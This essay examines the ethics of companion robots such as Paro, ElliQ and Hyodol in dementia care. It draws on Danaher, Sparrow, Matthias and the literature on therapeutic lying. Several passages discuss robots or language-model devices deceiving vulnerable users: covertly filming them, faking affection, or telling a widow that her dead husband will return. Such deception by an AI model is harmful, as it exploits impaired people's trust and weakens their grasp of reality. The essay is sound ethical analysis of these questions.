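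Her behaviour when she is not holding the cat would be better evidence. Someone who only enjoys the cat will stroke it, but she won't leave out milk for it or worry about who will look after it while she is in hospital. If the woman does these things, she probably believes more than she admits.

Mark Coeckelbergh, also a philosopher, compares such illusions to a magic show. As Sharkey and Sharkey explain his view, the magician and the audience create the illusion together, as a robot's designer and user do. The audience know they are watching a trick. They can enjoy it and try to work out how it was done, and nobody would say the magician has wronged them. The comparison fits Anthony Niemiec and his ElliQ rather well.

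The comparison with a magic show fails when the audience does not know there is a trick. Sharkey and Sharkey point out that very young children and older people with cognitive limitations are less likely to know. Someone whose understanding comes and goes may also know for part of the day and be deceived for the rest. People choose to go to magic shows, which have a clear beginning and end, whereas a resident may simply find a robot seal on her lap. The comparison excuses the people who put it there only if they have some reason to think she knows what it is.

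### What residents believe

There is much less evidence about residents' beliefs than about their moods, but individual cases show that some residents think the seal is alive. Sætra cites Norwegian journalists who filmed an old man in a care home who was convinced that Paro was a real animal. When the reporter suggested that it was not, he comforted the seal. Comforting the seal is stronger evidence of belief than stroking it, because people do not usually comfort a toy over something said about it. Still, a man who was knowingly playing along might have done the same.

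Other people do not seem to mind whether a robot is alive. Some older people told Sherry Turkle, who studies people's relationships with machines, and her colleagues that they loved the robot seal Paro whether or not it was real. A yes-or-no question about whether the seal is alive would not capture their attitude, because any answer might be a guess about something that doesn't interest them.

These reports do not show how many residents hold the belief. Neither does the doll study as Sharkey and Sharkey report it, since "many" could mean a third of the residents or nearly all of them. Van Maris, Zook and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Ethical Social Robots*, studied emotional deception over eight sessions in two retirement villages, partly because so little was known about longer contact with social robots. A useful survey of care homes would include separate questions about each mistake,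 repeated at different times of day. It would also include questions for staff about whether residents try to feed the robot or worry about it overnight.

### Danaher's three kinds of robotic deception

In *Robot Betrayal*, the philosopher John Danaher thinks that the usual definitions of deception suit robots badly, because people disagree about whether robots have intentions at all. He proposes that a robot deceives when it gives a signal that violates the expectations people normally attach to such signals, and this serves a further purpose of the robot or of someone behind it, such as its manufacturer. A signal can be a statement, a movement or a physical appearance.

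He then sorts deceptions by what the misleading signal is about.

- **External state deception** concerns the outside world. A medical robot might tell a healthy patient that she is ill in order to sell her a treatment.
- **Superficial state deception** concerns a capacity or feeling that the robot lacks. A robot might whimper as if it were in pain.
- **Hidden state deception** conceals a capacity that the robot has. A robot might turn its eyes away from someone while it films her with another camera.

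Danaher holds that the same rules apply to robots as to people when they mislead someone about the outside world. Most criticism of companion robots concerns the feelings and other inner states they appear to have, and he argues that this usually involves no deception, because nobody can look directly into another mind. A wife has to judge whether her husband loves her by how he behaves. If a robot consistently behaves as if it cares about someone, he argues, that person is entitled to treat its care as genuine. Discovering that the robot has no brain should not change this, he says, because people would not dismiss the feelings of a man who behaved normally if a scan showed that he had very little brain tissue.

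This does not mean that every signal is true. Painted eyes on a robot are not a good reason to think that it can see. The person has to check whether the rest of its behaviour fits with being able to see, for example whether its gaze follows her or it can describe her clothes.

Danaher's argument about what a careful observer may believe has two problems when applied to people who live with companion robots. First, residents as impaired as those in Queensland cannot check whether a robot's behaviour is complete and consistent, so the argument does not help them much. Danaher concedes that people can jump to conclusions and that others may exploit this. Second, people often know why a robot behaves as it does. If a weeping stranger turns out to be an actor reading from a script, most people stop taking the tears as evidence of grief, without examining his brain. Kim Ji-hee's scripts for the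 Hyodol doll weaken the evidence of its affection in the same way. Coggins (2025), in *Friends are not “electric” (characters)*, also rejects the idea that people can be friends with robots, and disputes some philosophers' sociological arguments for it.

Danaher thinks hidden state deception is the worst kind because it can amount to betrayal. He relies on Avishai Margalit's distinction between thin relations, such as buying something in a shop, and thick ones, such as friendship and family, which rest on shared history and carry duties of loyalty. Companies sell companion robots to fill thick relations, and a robot that shares someone's days and laughs with her can build that kind of bond. If it then uses her trust to hide something that works against her, such as collecting information about her, it betrays her. A shop that secretly collects the same information does her a lesser wrong.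 So in his view a company cannot easily justify the concealment by pointing to a wider benefit.

He believes that this argument works only if the bond is genuine, and that critics who call all such bonds fake cannot explain why spying by a companion robot is especially bad. But a fraudster who pretends to love a widow to get at her savings treats her worse than a burglar does, even though the love was fake from the start. Critics can therefore share his view of hidden cameras and still think that the robot's affection is an illusion.

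The public seems to agree with him about concealment. AIhub's *Will humans accept robots that can lie* (2024) describes a study in which Andres Rosero and colleagues asked almost 500 people to rate different types of robot deception. According to Neuroscience News' *Robot Deception*, participants tended to blame developers or owners for the deceptions they found unacceptable, especially when a robot hid what it could do. Participants judged imaginary cases, and residents who live with such robots might judge differently.

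### Four cases

The table applies the three definitions to two versions of the robotic seal, a companion that says it missed its owner, and a robot that a person secretly operates.

| Case | Intentionally created false belief | False belief, intended or not | Misleading signal with a further purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paro, moving | No | Yes, if she thinks it is alive or fond of her | Usually not |
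| Paro, switched off | No | Yes, if she thinks it is alive | No |
| Companion that says it missed her | Only if its makers want her to believe it | Yes, if she believes it | Not if the rest of its behaviour fits |
| Robot secretly operated by a person | Yes | Yes, if she thinks it works by itself | Yes, by hiding what it can do |

Under the definition that Sharkey and Sharkey defend, the moving seal and the still one are equally deceptive if the resident believes the same thing about both, so a plush toy can deceive her as fully as a robot. Critics who accept this definition and object only to robots must show that movement leads more people into the mistake, which is plausible but unproven, or that it makes the mistake worse. Under the strict definition, a carer can use either seal to deceive with a single sentence, for example by saying that the switched-off one is asleep so that the resident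 will think it is alive.

A companion robot that says it missed its owner is harder to judge. Matthias holds that a machine that says "I love you" necessarily deceives, because it has no such feeling. But if Carson is right that deception has to succeed, the machine doesn't deceive anyone who takes the words as part of a game. It is unclear what Hyodol's makers intend. Kim wanted its owners to feel needed, and a grandmother can feel needed by a doll either because she believes it misses her or because she enjoys pretending that it does. Danaher would accept affectionate words if the rest of the doll's behaviour matched them. "I waited for you all day" is unlikely to meet that condition, because the doll did nothing that could count as waiting while its owner was out.

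*Designing Socially Assistive Robots* proposes a relational approach, in which the ethics of these robots depends less on the nature of the human and the robot than on the patterns and consequences of their interaction. On this approach, it would matter more whether the grandmother now stays at home so that the doll will not be lonely than whether she correctly understands what the doll is.

In the last case, the owner makes the opposite mistake. She thinks she is talking to a machine, but a person in an office is listening and choosing the answers. Sorell and Draper's general definition covers this case because the operator means to stay hidden, though a definition limited to robots that pass for people or animals would not. A woman with dementia who insists that there is a lady inside the robot would be closer to the truth than a neighbour who tells her it is only a machine.

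Danaher compares robots secretly operated by a person to *Cyrano de Bergerac*, in which Roxane falls in love with Christian because of letters that Cyrano wrote. He asks whose motives the robot's signals really serve. The worst case would be a salesman operating the robot. But the operator might be a night nurse who enjoys the conversations and worries about the owner. The owner would then be talking to someone who has feelings and cares about her, but she would still be telling a stranger things she meant to tell only a machine.

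## Whether comfort based on a false belief is good for the person

Suppose a woman with dementia believes that the robotic seal on her lap is a live pup, and the belief makes her calmer. The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow has argued since 2002 that this kind of comfort does not improve her life, and that people who design robots to produce it wrong her. He first made the argument about Sony's Aibo and similar toys in *The march of the robot dogs*. *In the hands of machines?* (Sparrow and Sparrow, 2006), written with Linda Sparrow, a consultant in aged care, extended it to care robots.

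### The argument step by step

Taken together, the two papers argue as follows:

1. Robots have no experiences. They imitate feelings but do not have them.
2. People get the main benefits of a companion robot only if they mistake it, consciously or unconsciously, for something that does have feelings.
3. People have a weak duty to themselves to see the world accurately.
4. Most people want to be loved and to have friends, not merely to believe that they are loved and have friends.
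5. So comfort that depends on the mistake does not improve a person's life, and may harm it.
6. So it is wrong to design a robot to produce such comfort, or to give someone a robot while intending or foreseeing that she will make the mistake.

Sparrow accepts giving robots as toys. Someone might give an ageing relative a robotic dog to brighten her days, just as they might give her a television or a video game. If she begins to treat it as a real pet, Sparrow thinks the giver has done her a disservice, and has wronged her if they hoped for, intended or foresaw this. By this test, a care home may offer the robotic seal Paro as an amusement, but it has a problem once staff notice that a resident is worrying about whether the seal has eaten.

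The claim that robots have no experiences is the least disputed step, at least for the robots that people now own. Prescott's *Robots are not just tools* questions the assumption that robots could never have real emotions or intelligence, but only as a matter of what is possible. Sparrow accepts that his argument would no longer hold if someone built a robot with a real personality. Sparrow and Sparrow doubt that anyone will, because they think caring for someone involves responses that make sense only between creatures who share the same frailties. For example, a friend cries at someone's bedside partly because she knows what it is to suffer and knows that she will die too.

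### Whether the comfort needs a mistake

Sparrow thinks the benefits depend on a mistake because affection is reciprocal. He argues that people can love a robotic dog as they would a real one only if they believe that it loves them back and that its excitement when they come home is real happiness. He expects most owners to know that the dog is a robot, so he concludes that any who still love it like a pet hold the false belief unconsciously.

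This seems right for some benefits and wrong for others. Sparrow writes that stroking real animals relaxes people, and that animals are entertaining, give neighbours something to talk about, and make their owners feel needed and loved. He grants that a robotic pet could plausibly start conversations, and that one with fur and a warm body might relax people too. Neither effect requires anyone to think the robot is alive. In the Queensland trial, even the switched-off seal may have given some residents something pleasant to hold.

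Feeling needed is different. Judith Donath's essay *The Robot Dog Fetches for Whom?*, quoted in the RSPCA's *Do we love robots more than animals?*, discusses a boy playing fetch with a robotic dog. Donath argues that people play fetch for the dog's sake and enjoy it because the dog does, so the game loses its point if the dog enjoys nothing. She also describes how carefully the designers of Aibo, a robotic dog, encouraged the impression that it could enjoy things. It reacted quickly to a loud noise but paused before responding to some other things, as if it were thinking. Sparrow's claim is strongest against products that sell the feeling of being needed, such as Hyodol, a doll designed to depend on its owner, and weakest against a warm object that someone likes to stroke.

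Other philosophers deny that even affection requires a false belief. Rodogno (2016), in *Social robots, fiction, and sentimentality*, compares robotic pets with characters in novels and films. Readers cry over Anna Karenina although they know she never existed. If people can have real feelings about fiction without believing it is real, they can have real feelings about a robotic cat in the same way, and its owner need not be deluding herself, even unconsciously. Sweeney, in *Social Robots*, similarly argues that people create a fictional character on top of the machine, with its own wants and needs, and become attached to that character. She considers this attachment a valuable part of life, but not a reason to give robots moral consideration.

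The comparison with fiction has limits. A reader of *Anna Karenina* knows that she is reading a novel, but a person with severe dementia may not know that Paro, the robot seal, is a machine. In *Robot friends* (2016), the philosopher Alexis Elder makes this objection to comparing social robots with films. A good film can move people without wronging them, but she thinks that lonely and cognitively impaired residents are badly placed to tell a real friend from a convincing copy. 草野's *ソーシャルロボット倫理へのフィクション論的アプローチ*, a Japanese paper that builds on Rodogno's, argues that "make-believe" does not accurately describe what people do with social robots. For example, someone can flinch when Paro tosses its head without having decided to pretend.

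In *Dementia care, robot pets, and aliefs*, Martens and Hildebrand (2021) explain why some people treat a robotic pet as alive while knowing that it isn't, without assuming that they are pretending. They use the philosopher Tamar Gendler's term "alief" for an automatic reaction, in feeling and behaviour, to how something appears, which can go against what the person believes. A man standing on a glass floor high above a canyon may tremble although he has no doubt that the glass will hold, so he is not deceiving himself. Martens and Hildebrand think these pet owners are in the same position. They therefore reject Sparrow's claim that such owners deceive themselves, though they add that aliefs have risks of their own.

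*If you kick a robotic dog, is it wrong?*, in The Christian Science Monitor, describes an owner who fits the alief account well. Genie Boutchia felt guilty that her robotic dog, Lila, was getting less playtime than the other two animals in her home. When someone offered $850 for Lila, she felt even guiltier and decided not to sell. Sparrow would say that some part of her believed that Lila minded. The alief account explains her guilt as an automatic reaction, without this hidden belief. It is also a little easier to test, because automatic reactions should weaken when she stops to think about them. But a defender of Sparrow could still point out that keeping the dog was a considered decision.

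Even if people can enjoy a robot without a false belief about it, the enjoyment might be too slight to matter. Sparrow and Sparrow compare it to having an interesting view from the window, which is better than no view but a poor substitute for company. They also wrote in 2006 that no existing robot could hold a normal adult's interest for more than a few hours. This is no longer true of everyone, since Anthony Niemiec has used his ElliQ for about four years without taking it for a person. *Reflecting, Evoking, and Reshaping Connection* (2026), a diary and interview study of people with social robots at home, found that they associated human companionship with shared experiences and mutual effort. They valued robots for being useful, as an outlet for their feelings, and for changing their contact with other people, rather than as imitation friends. These benefits do not seem to depend on a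 false belief, but the study cannot show whether people who can no longer keep a diary or answer interview questions get them too.

*How to feel about emotionalized artificial intelligence?* restates Sparrow and Sparrow's argument so that it covers emotional relationships with AI systems in general. The restated argument presupposes that a person in such a relationship believes the AI has emotions. The article considers at least one of the argument's premises unconvincing or open to dispute. The presupposition is the weak point, because an owner can be attached to a robot while knowing that the attachment goes only one way, as some people are attached to a singer they will never meet.

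### Sentimentality

In the 2002 paper, Sparrow also criticises the feelings themselves. He holds that some feelings make sense only towards certain objects, and that the feelings appropriate towards a robot are the same as those for a car, a wristwatch or an antique settee. A family might reasonably be sad to lose a robotic dog that their children grew up with, but they would be missing the memories it brought back. He thinks that grieving for the robot itself, or loving it as a friend, is "morally deplorable" sentimentality that adds nothing to a life. He compares it with romantic love for an animal, which few people would think better than no romantic love at all.

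It is unfair to compare the owner of a robotic cat to someone in love with an animal. People object to romantic love for an animal for several reasons, including the likely harm to the animal, and none of these applies to a widow who is fond of a toy. Sparrow concedes that it may be "over-dramatic" to call her happiness unethical when it is merely foolish, and he directs his moral criticism mainly at the people who make such robots.

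Russell Blackford replied to Robert Sparrow in *Robots and reality* (2012). He accepts that a life spent in ignorance of important but unwelcome truths is seriously defective. But he also says that people may need some misunderstanding of reality to be healthy and successful, and that it is unclear how insistent anyone should be about the truth, according to the abstract on PhilArchive. He regards sentimentality about robotic pets as one of the small indulgences people already allow themselves, and thinks it can coexist with ordinary honesty. Mark Coeckelbergh, in Lancaster University's summary, likens people's relations with robots to children's relations with dolls and teddy bears, and adults' relations with pets and favourite gadgets.

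Sparrow's later work weakens the charge against people with dementia. In *Virtue and vice in our relationships with robots*, he holds that acting kindly towards a robot is at best morally neutral, because a virtuous person pays attention to the difference between a representation and the real thing. But he allows that spontaneous kindness may be a virtue when someone might be forgiven for mistaking the robot for a real animal or person. Such cases are generally rare but probably quite common in dementia care. The old man in Norway who took Paro for a live animal and comforted it was perhaps being kind in this way. Coeckelbergh (2021), in *Does kindness towards robots lead to virtue?*, asks how much illusion it takes to prevent virtue, and whether the object of kindness has to be real.

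Rodogno also rejects the charge of sentimentality, but he worries that if robotic companions become widespread, people could lose valuable ways of living that help to define who they are. Keeping a real animal may be one of them. UnHerd's *Robo dogs are man's best fiend* (2026) quotes comments under a promotional video for Tombot's robotic puppy. One viewer who had lost a dog could not bear to lose another and thought the robot "perfect". Another was glad that a robot "doesn't die in a dozen years". The writer expects robotic dogs to spread from care homes to everyone else because they are so convenient. Sparrow argues that the inconvenience is part of what makes real pets matter, since owners organise their days around them and tell stories for years about the cake the dog ate. This is a good reason for a healthy person to hesitate before replacing a dog with a robot, but it has little bearing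 on a resident whose care home doesn't allow dogs.

### The experience machine and the happy pill

Sparrow and Sparrow argue that the comfort doesn't improve people's lives, mainly on the basis of a thought experiment by the philosopher Robert Nozick. In 1974 he imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked, so convincingly that they would take them for real life. Most people say they would not want to spend their lives connected to it. Sparrow and Sparrow conclude that people want the world to be a certain way, not just to have experiences as if it were. Someone in the machine might be happier than before but would not, in their view, be better off.

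In an earlier version, Sparrow imagines connecting grandparents to a virtual reality device that convinces them they have a busy social life, with parties, ballroom dances and skiing trips. In fact they are in bed in a drab nursing home room and hardly see anybody. He expects few people to find this acceptable, even if the grandparents were willing, and infers that illusory experiences "do not count for anything in a human life".

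The example combines an illusion with neglect, and much of the horror comes from the drab room and the absence of visitors. If the grandparents had the same visitors as before, and the machine gave them the illusion of skiing for 15 minutes on Monday, Wednesday and Friday afternoons, many people would probably call it a nice idea. Residents in the Queensland trial spent about that much time with Paro.

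The conclusion is also stronger than the example supports. Someone who refuses to enter the machine shows that she cares about something besides her experiences, but she may still care about her experiences a great deal. A theory on which real friendship is better than imaginary friendship, and imaginary friendship is better than misery, would also explain why most people refuse.

Later experiments give more reason for caution about the intuition. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard suspected that people reject the machine partly because they prefer the life they are used to. In a study published in 2010, he asked students to imagine finding out that they had been living in such a machine for years, and to decide whether to stay. Of those told that their real life was in a maximum-security prison, nearly nine in ten chose to stay. About half chose to stay in each of two other groups, one told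 nothing about their real life and the other told that they were really multimillionaire artists living in Monaco. If contact with reality mattered to people as much as Nozick's example suggests, far more students should have wanted to leave.

Another philosopher, Dan Weijers, changed the question to one closer to a carer's. He asked people to choose on behalf of a stranger who had unknowingly spent about half his life in a machine, where he had most of his best experiences. Roughly half chose the machine for him.

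About half of the students who read nothing about their real life were still willing to give up the life they had for it, which is hard to explain if only pleasant experiences matter. But people's answers also depended on the details, especially on how bad the alternative was. This matters for residents who would otherwise spend the afternoon frightened or bored, since their situation is closer to the prisoner's than to the artist's. However, the students made an informed, hypothetical choice about their own lives, while a resident who thinks that a robot seal is alive has made no such choice.

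Sparrow argues in a footnote that if it doesn't matter whether happiness rests on an accurate view of the world, it would be simpler to give lonely older people large doses of antidepressants, opiates or other "happy pills" than to develop expensive robots. This is a fair challenge to anyone who thinks a low agitation score is enough, because a heavily sedated resident would also score low.

Defenders of the robots have a good answer to the comparison as he states it, however. High doses of opiates cause falls, confusion and addiction and dull people's other pleasures, while a robotic seal leaves a resident awake and able to talk to people. If only experience matters, the pills are still worse, because they lead to worse experiences overall. Many doctors would prescribe a pill that made a lonely woman content, kept her alert and had no side effects. They would want to tell her what it was,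 but that is a worry about deception, not about whether the contentment is good for her.

### A duty to see the world accurately

Sparrow says the duty to see the world accurately is weak and allows exceptions. He notes that people who overestimate their abilities often perform better, and that self-deception may sometimes even be virtuous. He applies the duty when a delusion leads someone to spend time and energy on a worthless relationship. The duty therefore gives little basis for criticising someone who spends fifteen minutes with a robotic seal.

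It is an even weaker basis for criticising a resident with severe dementia. People have no duty to do what they cannot do, and she cannot reliably recognise her own daughter, let alone work out whether a warm, moving, crying animal is a machine. The duty may apply to someone with mild dementia while she is lucid, but it is hard to see how it could oblige her to remember later what she learned then.

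Sparrow and Sparrow can reply that the duty passes to others. They write that it is bad to prolong someone's deception as well as to be deceived. But a duty not to mislead someone else is different from the duty to oneself that their argument began with, so it needs its own defence. They offer two defences. The first is that the illusion harms the person, and whether it does depends on what makes a life go well. The second is that deceiving someone, even to make her happy, treats her as an object to manipulate. This idea comes from Immanuel Kant, who held that people must never treat others merely as means to their own ends.

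Kant's idea would still apply if the illusion did the woman no harm, so it is the more useful defence for someone who can no longer see things accurately. It applies most clearly to a company that wants her to think the robot loves her, or to a carer who tells her that the seal is hungry, and less clearly to a carer who offers her something soft, watches her enjoy it, and says nothing either way. In *The ethics of pet robots in dementia care settings*, a study of professionals in dementia care, the participants often went along with a resident's belief that the robot was a real animal. They cared more about how the robots affected residents than about whether they were deceptive, and considered a lifelike appearance an advantage. Their experience is some evidence, but they are not neutral judges, because calmer residents make their own work easier.

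### How the argument fares under each account of wellbeing

Hedonists hold that only how a life feels matters, so they see some value in the pleasure of stroking an imaginary pup. They can still object to particular illusions, because false beliefs can also make people miserable. In AusDoc's *Are we deliberately deceiving patients?*, the researcher Wei Qi Koh reports that people have thought a robotic pet was dead when its battery ran out. Someone who thinks the pet is alive may grieve, and may grieve again the next time if she forgets the explanation. Hedonists should also count the pleasures that a robot displaces. If the residents who gain least from Paro would have enjoyed a conversation more, a hedonist should prefer the conversation.

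Sparrow and Sparrow's argument works best for a desire theorist, because a woman who wants a friend and gets a machine has not got what she wants, however pleased she is. She may also stop looking for a real friend, which is why Sparrow and Sparrow think an illusion can leave people worse off. Monash University's *AI imaginary friends no substitute for human connection* reports Sparrow's similar argument that chatbots and avatars for older people provide only an illusion of social connection and could make isolation worse.

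Not everyone wants love from a robot. The viewers who admired Tombot's puppy wanted something like a dog that would not die or make a mess, and a robot gives them that. In *Building a companion*, Berlinger et al. (2026) use the idea of authenticity to think about older people's relationships with robots such as ElliQ. A man who knows what his device is and likes it anyway may have an authentic relationship with it, though not a friendship. Sparrow and Sparrow write about what "most of us" want. They propose asking the people concerned, which is the proper way to check this. For residents who can no longer say what they want, the answer depends partly on whether their earlier wishes still count. A woman who always said she hated being fooled is a different case from one who always talked to her dolls.

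Objective-list theorists, who think that friendship, knowledge and pleasure are all good for people, have a more mixed answer than Sparrow's. A resident who takes Paro, a robotic seal, for a pet gains some pleasure but has a false belief and does not gain a friend. The false belief is a small loss for someone who already misunderstands much of what is happening around her, and the pleasure might well be worth more. In *Robots in aged care*, Sparrow (2015) relies on objective elements of welfare when he calls a future in which robots provide all the care for very old people a dystopia, even if those people are happy. This is persuasive, because they would have almost no friendship or respect from others, and pleasure could not easily make up for that. The argument is much weaker for a home where a resident has human carers, a daughter who visits and Paro for an hour a week.

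To show that the resident's comfort adds nothing to her life, Sparrow needs a stricter theory, on which pleasure is good only when its object deserves it. He comes close to this in 2002, when he argues that loving something evil, callous or worthless is not good for a person. Some philosophers accept this theory, and it gives the right answer about a man who enjoys other people's pain. But it seems too harsh for a woman who enjoys cuddling a robot seal. Her pleasure harms nobody, and if it is worthless because the seal is not real, then so is the pleasure of someone who wakes up happy from a dream about her late husband.

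## Comforting lies in dementia care, told by staff and by machines

A widow with dementia asks when her husband will be home, having forgotten that he died six years ago. Telling her "He'll be back at six" would probably calm her. It would also be a therapeutic lie, a false statement made to a person with dementia to spare them distress. Care staff told such lies long before anyone sold talking robots to older people, so the experience of staff is a good starting point for deciding what a robot should say to her.

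*What is Truth?* (Kirtley and Williamson, 2022) describes an inquiry by the Mental Health Foundation, a British charity, into truth and lying in dementia care. The inquiry's panel of 21 met ten times between 2014 and 2016 and included two people with dementia and two carers. Kirtley and Williamson give the example of Nora, a widow who asks for her husband, John. They place the answers on a range from the whole truth to lying. The options in between are to look for another meaning in her question, distract her, or go along with her. The panel advises carers to start as close to the truth as possible and move away from it only if it causes "unnecessary distress".

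### Five ways to answer Nora

The panel heard how staff in one care home told Nora the truth. They took her to her room, away from the other residents, and used photographs to talk her through John's life and the funeral she had attended. They stayed while she grieved. She was also relieved, because she could stop searching for him. The panel admits that this will not always work. It also takes time and skill, and is very different from telling her in a corridor that John is dead.

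Another carer might say that John sounds wonderful and ask Nora how they met. This may show whether she wants John himself or something he gave her, such as a hug or a talk about the children over dinner, which a carer may be able to provide. The carer need not say anything false. The inquiry heard of another woman, who refused to get up in the mornings and heard the voices of "gangsters". Staff wanted her detained under mental health law, but her family explained that youths selling drugs in the flat above had once burned her out of her home. Staff had been standing outside her room in a group to discuss her care, much as the gang might have done. A soothing lie would not have changed this. When staff began to go in one at a time and sit with her first, the voices eventually diminished and she came off her medication.

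A carer who knows that Nora loves flowers might distract her by claiming to be unsure where John is and suggesting that they take their tea out to the garden, where there are new tulips. The panel regards this as a temporary measure, since whatever made Nora anxious may remain. The reply is also less honest than it seems, because the carer knows that John is dead.

Going along with Nora's belief is very similar to lying to her. If she asks whether John is still at work, a carer who goes along with her says that this makes sense, since it is only half past two, and that John is a hard worker. A carer who lies says that it is only half past two and John is still at work. The panel treats going along as much milder, because the carer is supposed neither to confirm nor to deny what Nora believes. It would allow the lie only to protect someone's physical or mental safety, for example when Nora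 is shouting at another resident whom she accuses of hiding John, or as a last resort to get her to accept care she needs.

But in both cases Nora ends up believing that John is alive, at work and coming home this evening. The carer who goes along with Nora may be less to blame because she did not plant this belief, but she has strengthened it. Kirtley and Williamson explain that the panel avoided the word "lie" for such answers because its moral connotations hindered open discussion. Avoiding the word probably helps staff talk about what they do, but it may also stop them noticing when they have deceived someone. A practical advantage of going along is that the carer can drop the subject as soon as Nora does, while a lie often adds a detail, such as a time, that Nora may remember.

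The panel lets carers judge how much distress is unnecessary, and suggests they go by what happened last time. If the truth made Nora much worse, they should avoid it for some time. If it only confused her a little, they should try again, because honesty builds trust. The panel does not want carers to shield her from every sad feeling, since grief is part of adult life.

### How often staff lie, and why

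The psychologist Ian James and colleagues surveyed 112 care home staff for a 2006 study. Nearly all of them, 96% or 98% depending on the account, admitted lying to residents with dementia. One member of the inquiry panel says that 98% of professional carers use untruths "on a regular basis", which goes further than admitting to having lied. But staff may underestimate how often they lie, as clinicians found they had in a training programme described in *Telling a 'good or white lie'* (Casey, Lynch and colleagues, 2019).

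In the 2006 survey, 85% of staff wanted guidelines, and James and colleagues wrote twelve. Under these guidelines, according to FutureLearn's *Guidelines on therapeutic lying*, homes should record the circumstances in which staff should not lie to a resident and teach staff alternatives. Managers and relatives should support staff who have lied appropriately. In a later survey, *Therapeutic lying in dementia care* (2013), 20 of about 29 respondents said they had lied to someone who lacked capacity because they judged it to be in the person's best interests, and 19 said they had approved lies by carers. Only about half thought the guidelines were an ethical guide to practice. All these figures are self-reported by staff. They show that lying is normal in dementia care, but not that it makes residents calmer.

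Cox, Cheong and Ooi (2023), in *The use of deception in dementia-care robots*, list several reasons for lying, which are getting someone to take medication, avoiding aggression, relieving stress, going along with a mistake and spending less time on explanations. They define a therapeutic lie as one that benefits the person receiving care and not the carer, but spending less time on explanations benefits the carer at least as much. They also cite a study of Norwegian nursing homes by Øye and Jacobsen, who class white lies as "informal restraint", along with pressure, offers and threats. Cox and colleagues connect some of this deception with a lack of resources. Lying to a resident takes a few seconds, while telling the truth properly may take much of an afternoon, so staff in a short-staffed home will probably lie more, whatever its guidelines say.

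### What people with dementia think about being lied to

Day, James and colleagues (2011), in *Do people with dementia find lies and deception in dementia care acceptable?*, interviewed people with dementia individually, then interviewed them again to develop a theory. Participants accepted lies that were in the best interests of the person with dementia. Whether a lie was in the person's best interests depended, among other things, on whether the person was aware of it and why the carer told it.

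Casey and colleagues held three focus groups in Ireland and Northern Ireland with 14 people who had memory problems, and three more with 18 unpaid carers. Some of those with memory problems said at first that lying was never acceptable, but several softened this view when they thought about distress. One asked "what good is making her suffer because she'll forget all about it again". Others preferred changing the subject. They thought nobody should lie to a person who was likely to realise it, and one wanted to be told about a death "because I'm at that stage". They also thought anyone who lied to them had to know them well and should consult their family.

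Some participants said the idea of being lied to made them feel more vulnerable and at risk of losing control, which is a reason not to treat the studies as permission to lie. The participants came from dementia advocacy groups and could follow an hour's group discussion, so they were mostly imagining a later stage of the illness. Someone at Nora's stage might care more about how she feels in the next ten minutes than she had expected to. She might also still be as horrified at being fooled as she was at sixty, which is one reason for asking people about their wishes early in the illness.

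### Trust, distress and respect

Casey and colleagues explain how the main ethical theories treat such lies. Kant thought that lying was always wrong. Utilitarians, who judge acts by their consequences, can approve of a lie that leaves Nora better off overall. Virtue ethicists ask whether a person of good character would tell it, and care ethicists ask whether it sustains Nora's relationship with the carer.

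Casey and colleagues count the ethicist Maartje Schermer among the researchers who warn that lies can damage trust. Kirtley and Williamson give an example of an untruth that protects trust. A woman with dementia accuses her daughter of taking her shoes. If the daughter denies it, they will quarrel, but if she finds the shoes and apologises for taking them, her mother forgives her and relaxes. The apology works because nobody else contradicts it. Nora, however, lives among many people. If she asks for John and one carer says that he is at work, another that he has died and a third that she doesn't know, Nora may stop trusting any of them. The panel therefore wants everyone who looks after a person to agree on the answer and write down what works.

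The argument for lying to prevent distress is strongest when the person cannot remember the truth. If Nora forgets each time that John is dead, every correction may hurt her like the first, and she never reaches the later stages of grief. Kirtley and Williamson suggest that repeatedly telling someone the full truth and causing unnecessary distress could amount to degrading treatment under human rights law, and that repeatedly lying to them could too. Lying can also distress family carers. One woman always went along with her mother's beliefs because nothing else kept her mother calm, and she felt that her whole life had become untrue.

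Philosophers disagree about which answer respects Nora. *In defence of telling the truth to patients with dementia* argues that a person's dignity depends partly on how others treat her, so carers must protect it all the more when she no longer can. It says they should learn how to give bad news with the least harm, instead of lying because it is easier. Carter, in *Grief, trauma and mistaken identity*, holds that respecting people with dementia as moral equals sometimes requires deceiving them.

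Schermer's position lies between these. She argues that we can lie only to someone who has some ability to tell truth from falsehood, and that dementia gradually takes this ability away. Nora still takes in what others tell her. She asks a clear question and will act on the answer, so most of the ordinary reasons against lying still apply to her, although Schermer accepts that a person's wellbeing can sometimes outweigh them.

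The panel's order of preference seems right to me as a rule of thumb, but staff need time to try the truthful answers first.

### When a machine answers

Suppose Nora lives alone, and at two in the morning she asks the talking companion on her kitchen table when John will be home. A device that runs on a language model, as the Hyodol doll partly does, could give any of the five answers.

Researchers know much less about comforting lies from machines than about those from staff. *Social Robots for People Living with Dementia (2025)*, a review of the literature on robots and deception, notes that earlier work on deception in dementia care was mostly about human carers. It adds that other people usually decide whether to deceive a person with dementia, rather than deciding with her.

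The public seems to tolerate this kind of lie. Cyprus Mail's *If robots could lie would we be okay with it* (2024) reports on a study by Andres Rosero and colleagues, whose respondents recognised every type of robot lie as deceptive but approved of some. In one imaginary case, almost identical to Nora's, a robot tells a woman with Alzheimer's disease that her late husband will soon be home. Respondents approved of this lie more than the others, mainly because it spared her pain. A real device, however, might have to answer the same question every night.

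### Matthias's four conditions

Matthias (2015), in *Robot lies in health care*, sets four conditions under which a robot may deceive a patient, and thinks deception is sometimes even the right thing to do. As Cox and colleagues summarise them, the deception must be in the patient's best interests, increase her autonomy, do no harm and be transparent. Matthias was writing about false impressions of what a machine can do, as when an older person overestimates how much a talking robot understands, which is an easier case than a lie about a dead husband.

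To act in Nora's best interests, the robot would have to determine that the truth hurts her badly, that gentler answers have failed, and that the lie will not leave her worse off. Kirtley and Williamson suggest checking the effects of a lie afterwards. If a carer persuades a man to wash by inventing a visit from a friend, the check is whether he forgets about the friend or spends the day angry that nobody came. A robot could record how Nora reacted to each answer, and might do this more reliably than tired night staff. But a calm voice is poor evidence that she is well, and the robot may miss other signs, such as her standing at the window at six.

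The condition about autonomy is the hardest to meet. If Nora believes that John will be back at six, she may refuse to eat until he comes. A false belief about the robot can meet the condition more easily, since someone who thinks the robot understands her may talk to it freely and so manage to phone her sister. Matthews and Kennett (2021), in *Respecting agency in dementia care*, ask when truthfulness should give way if the aim is to respect a person's agency, roughly her ability to act for her own reasons. On this approach, a lie might be acceptable if Nora is too panicked to do anything else and it lets her get on with her evening, but not if it keeps her waiting by the door.

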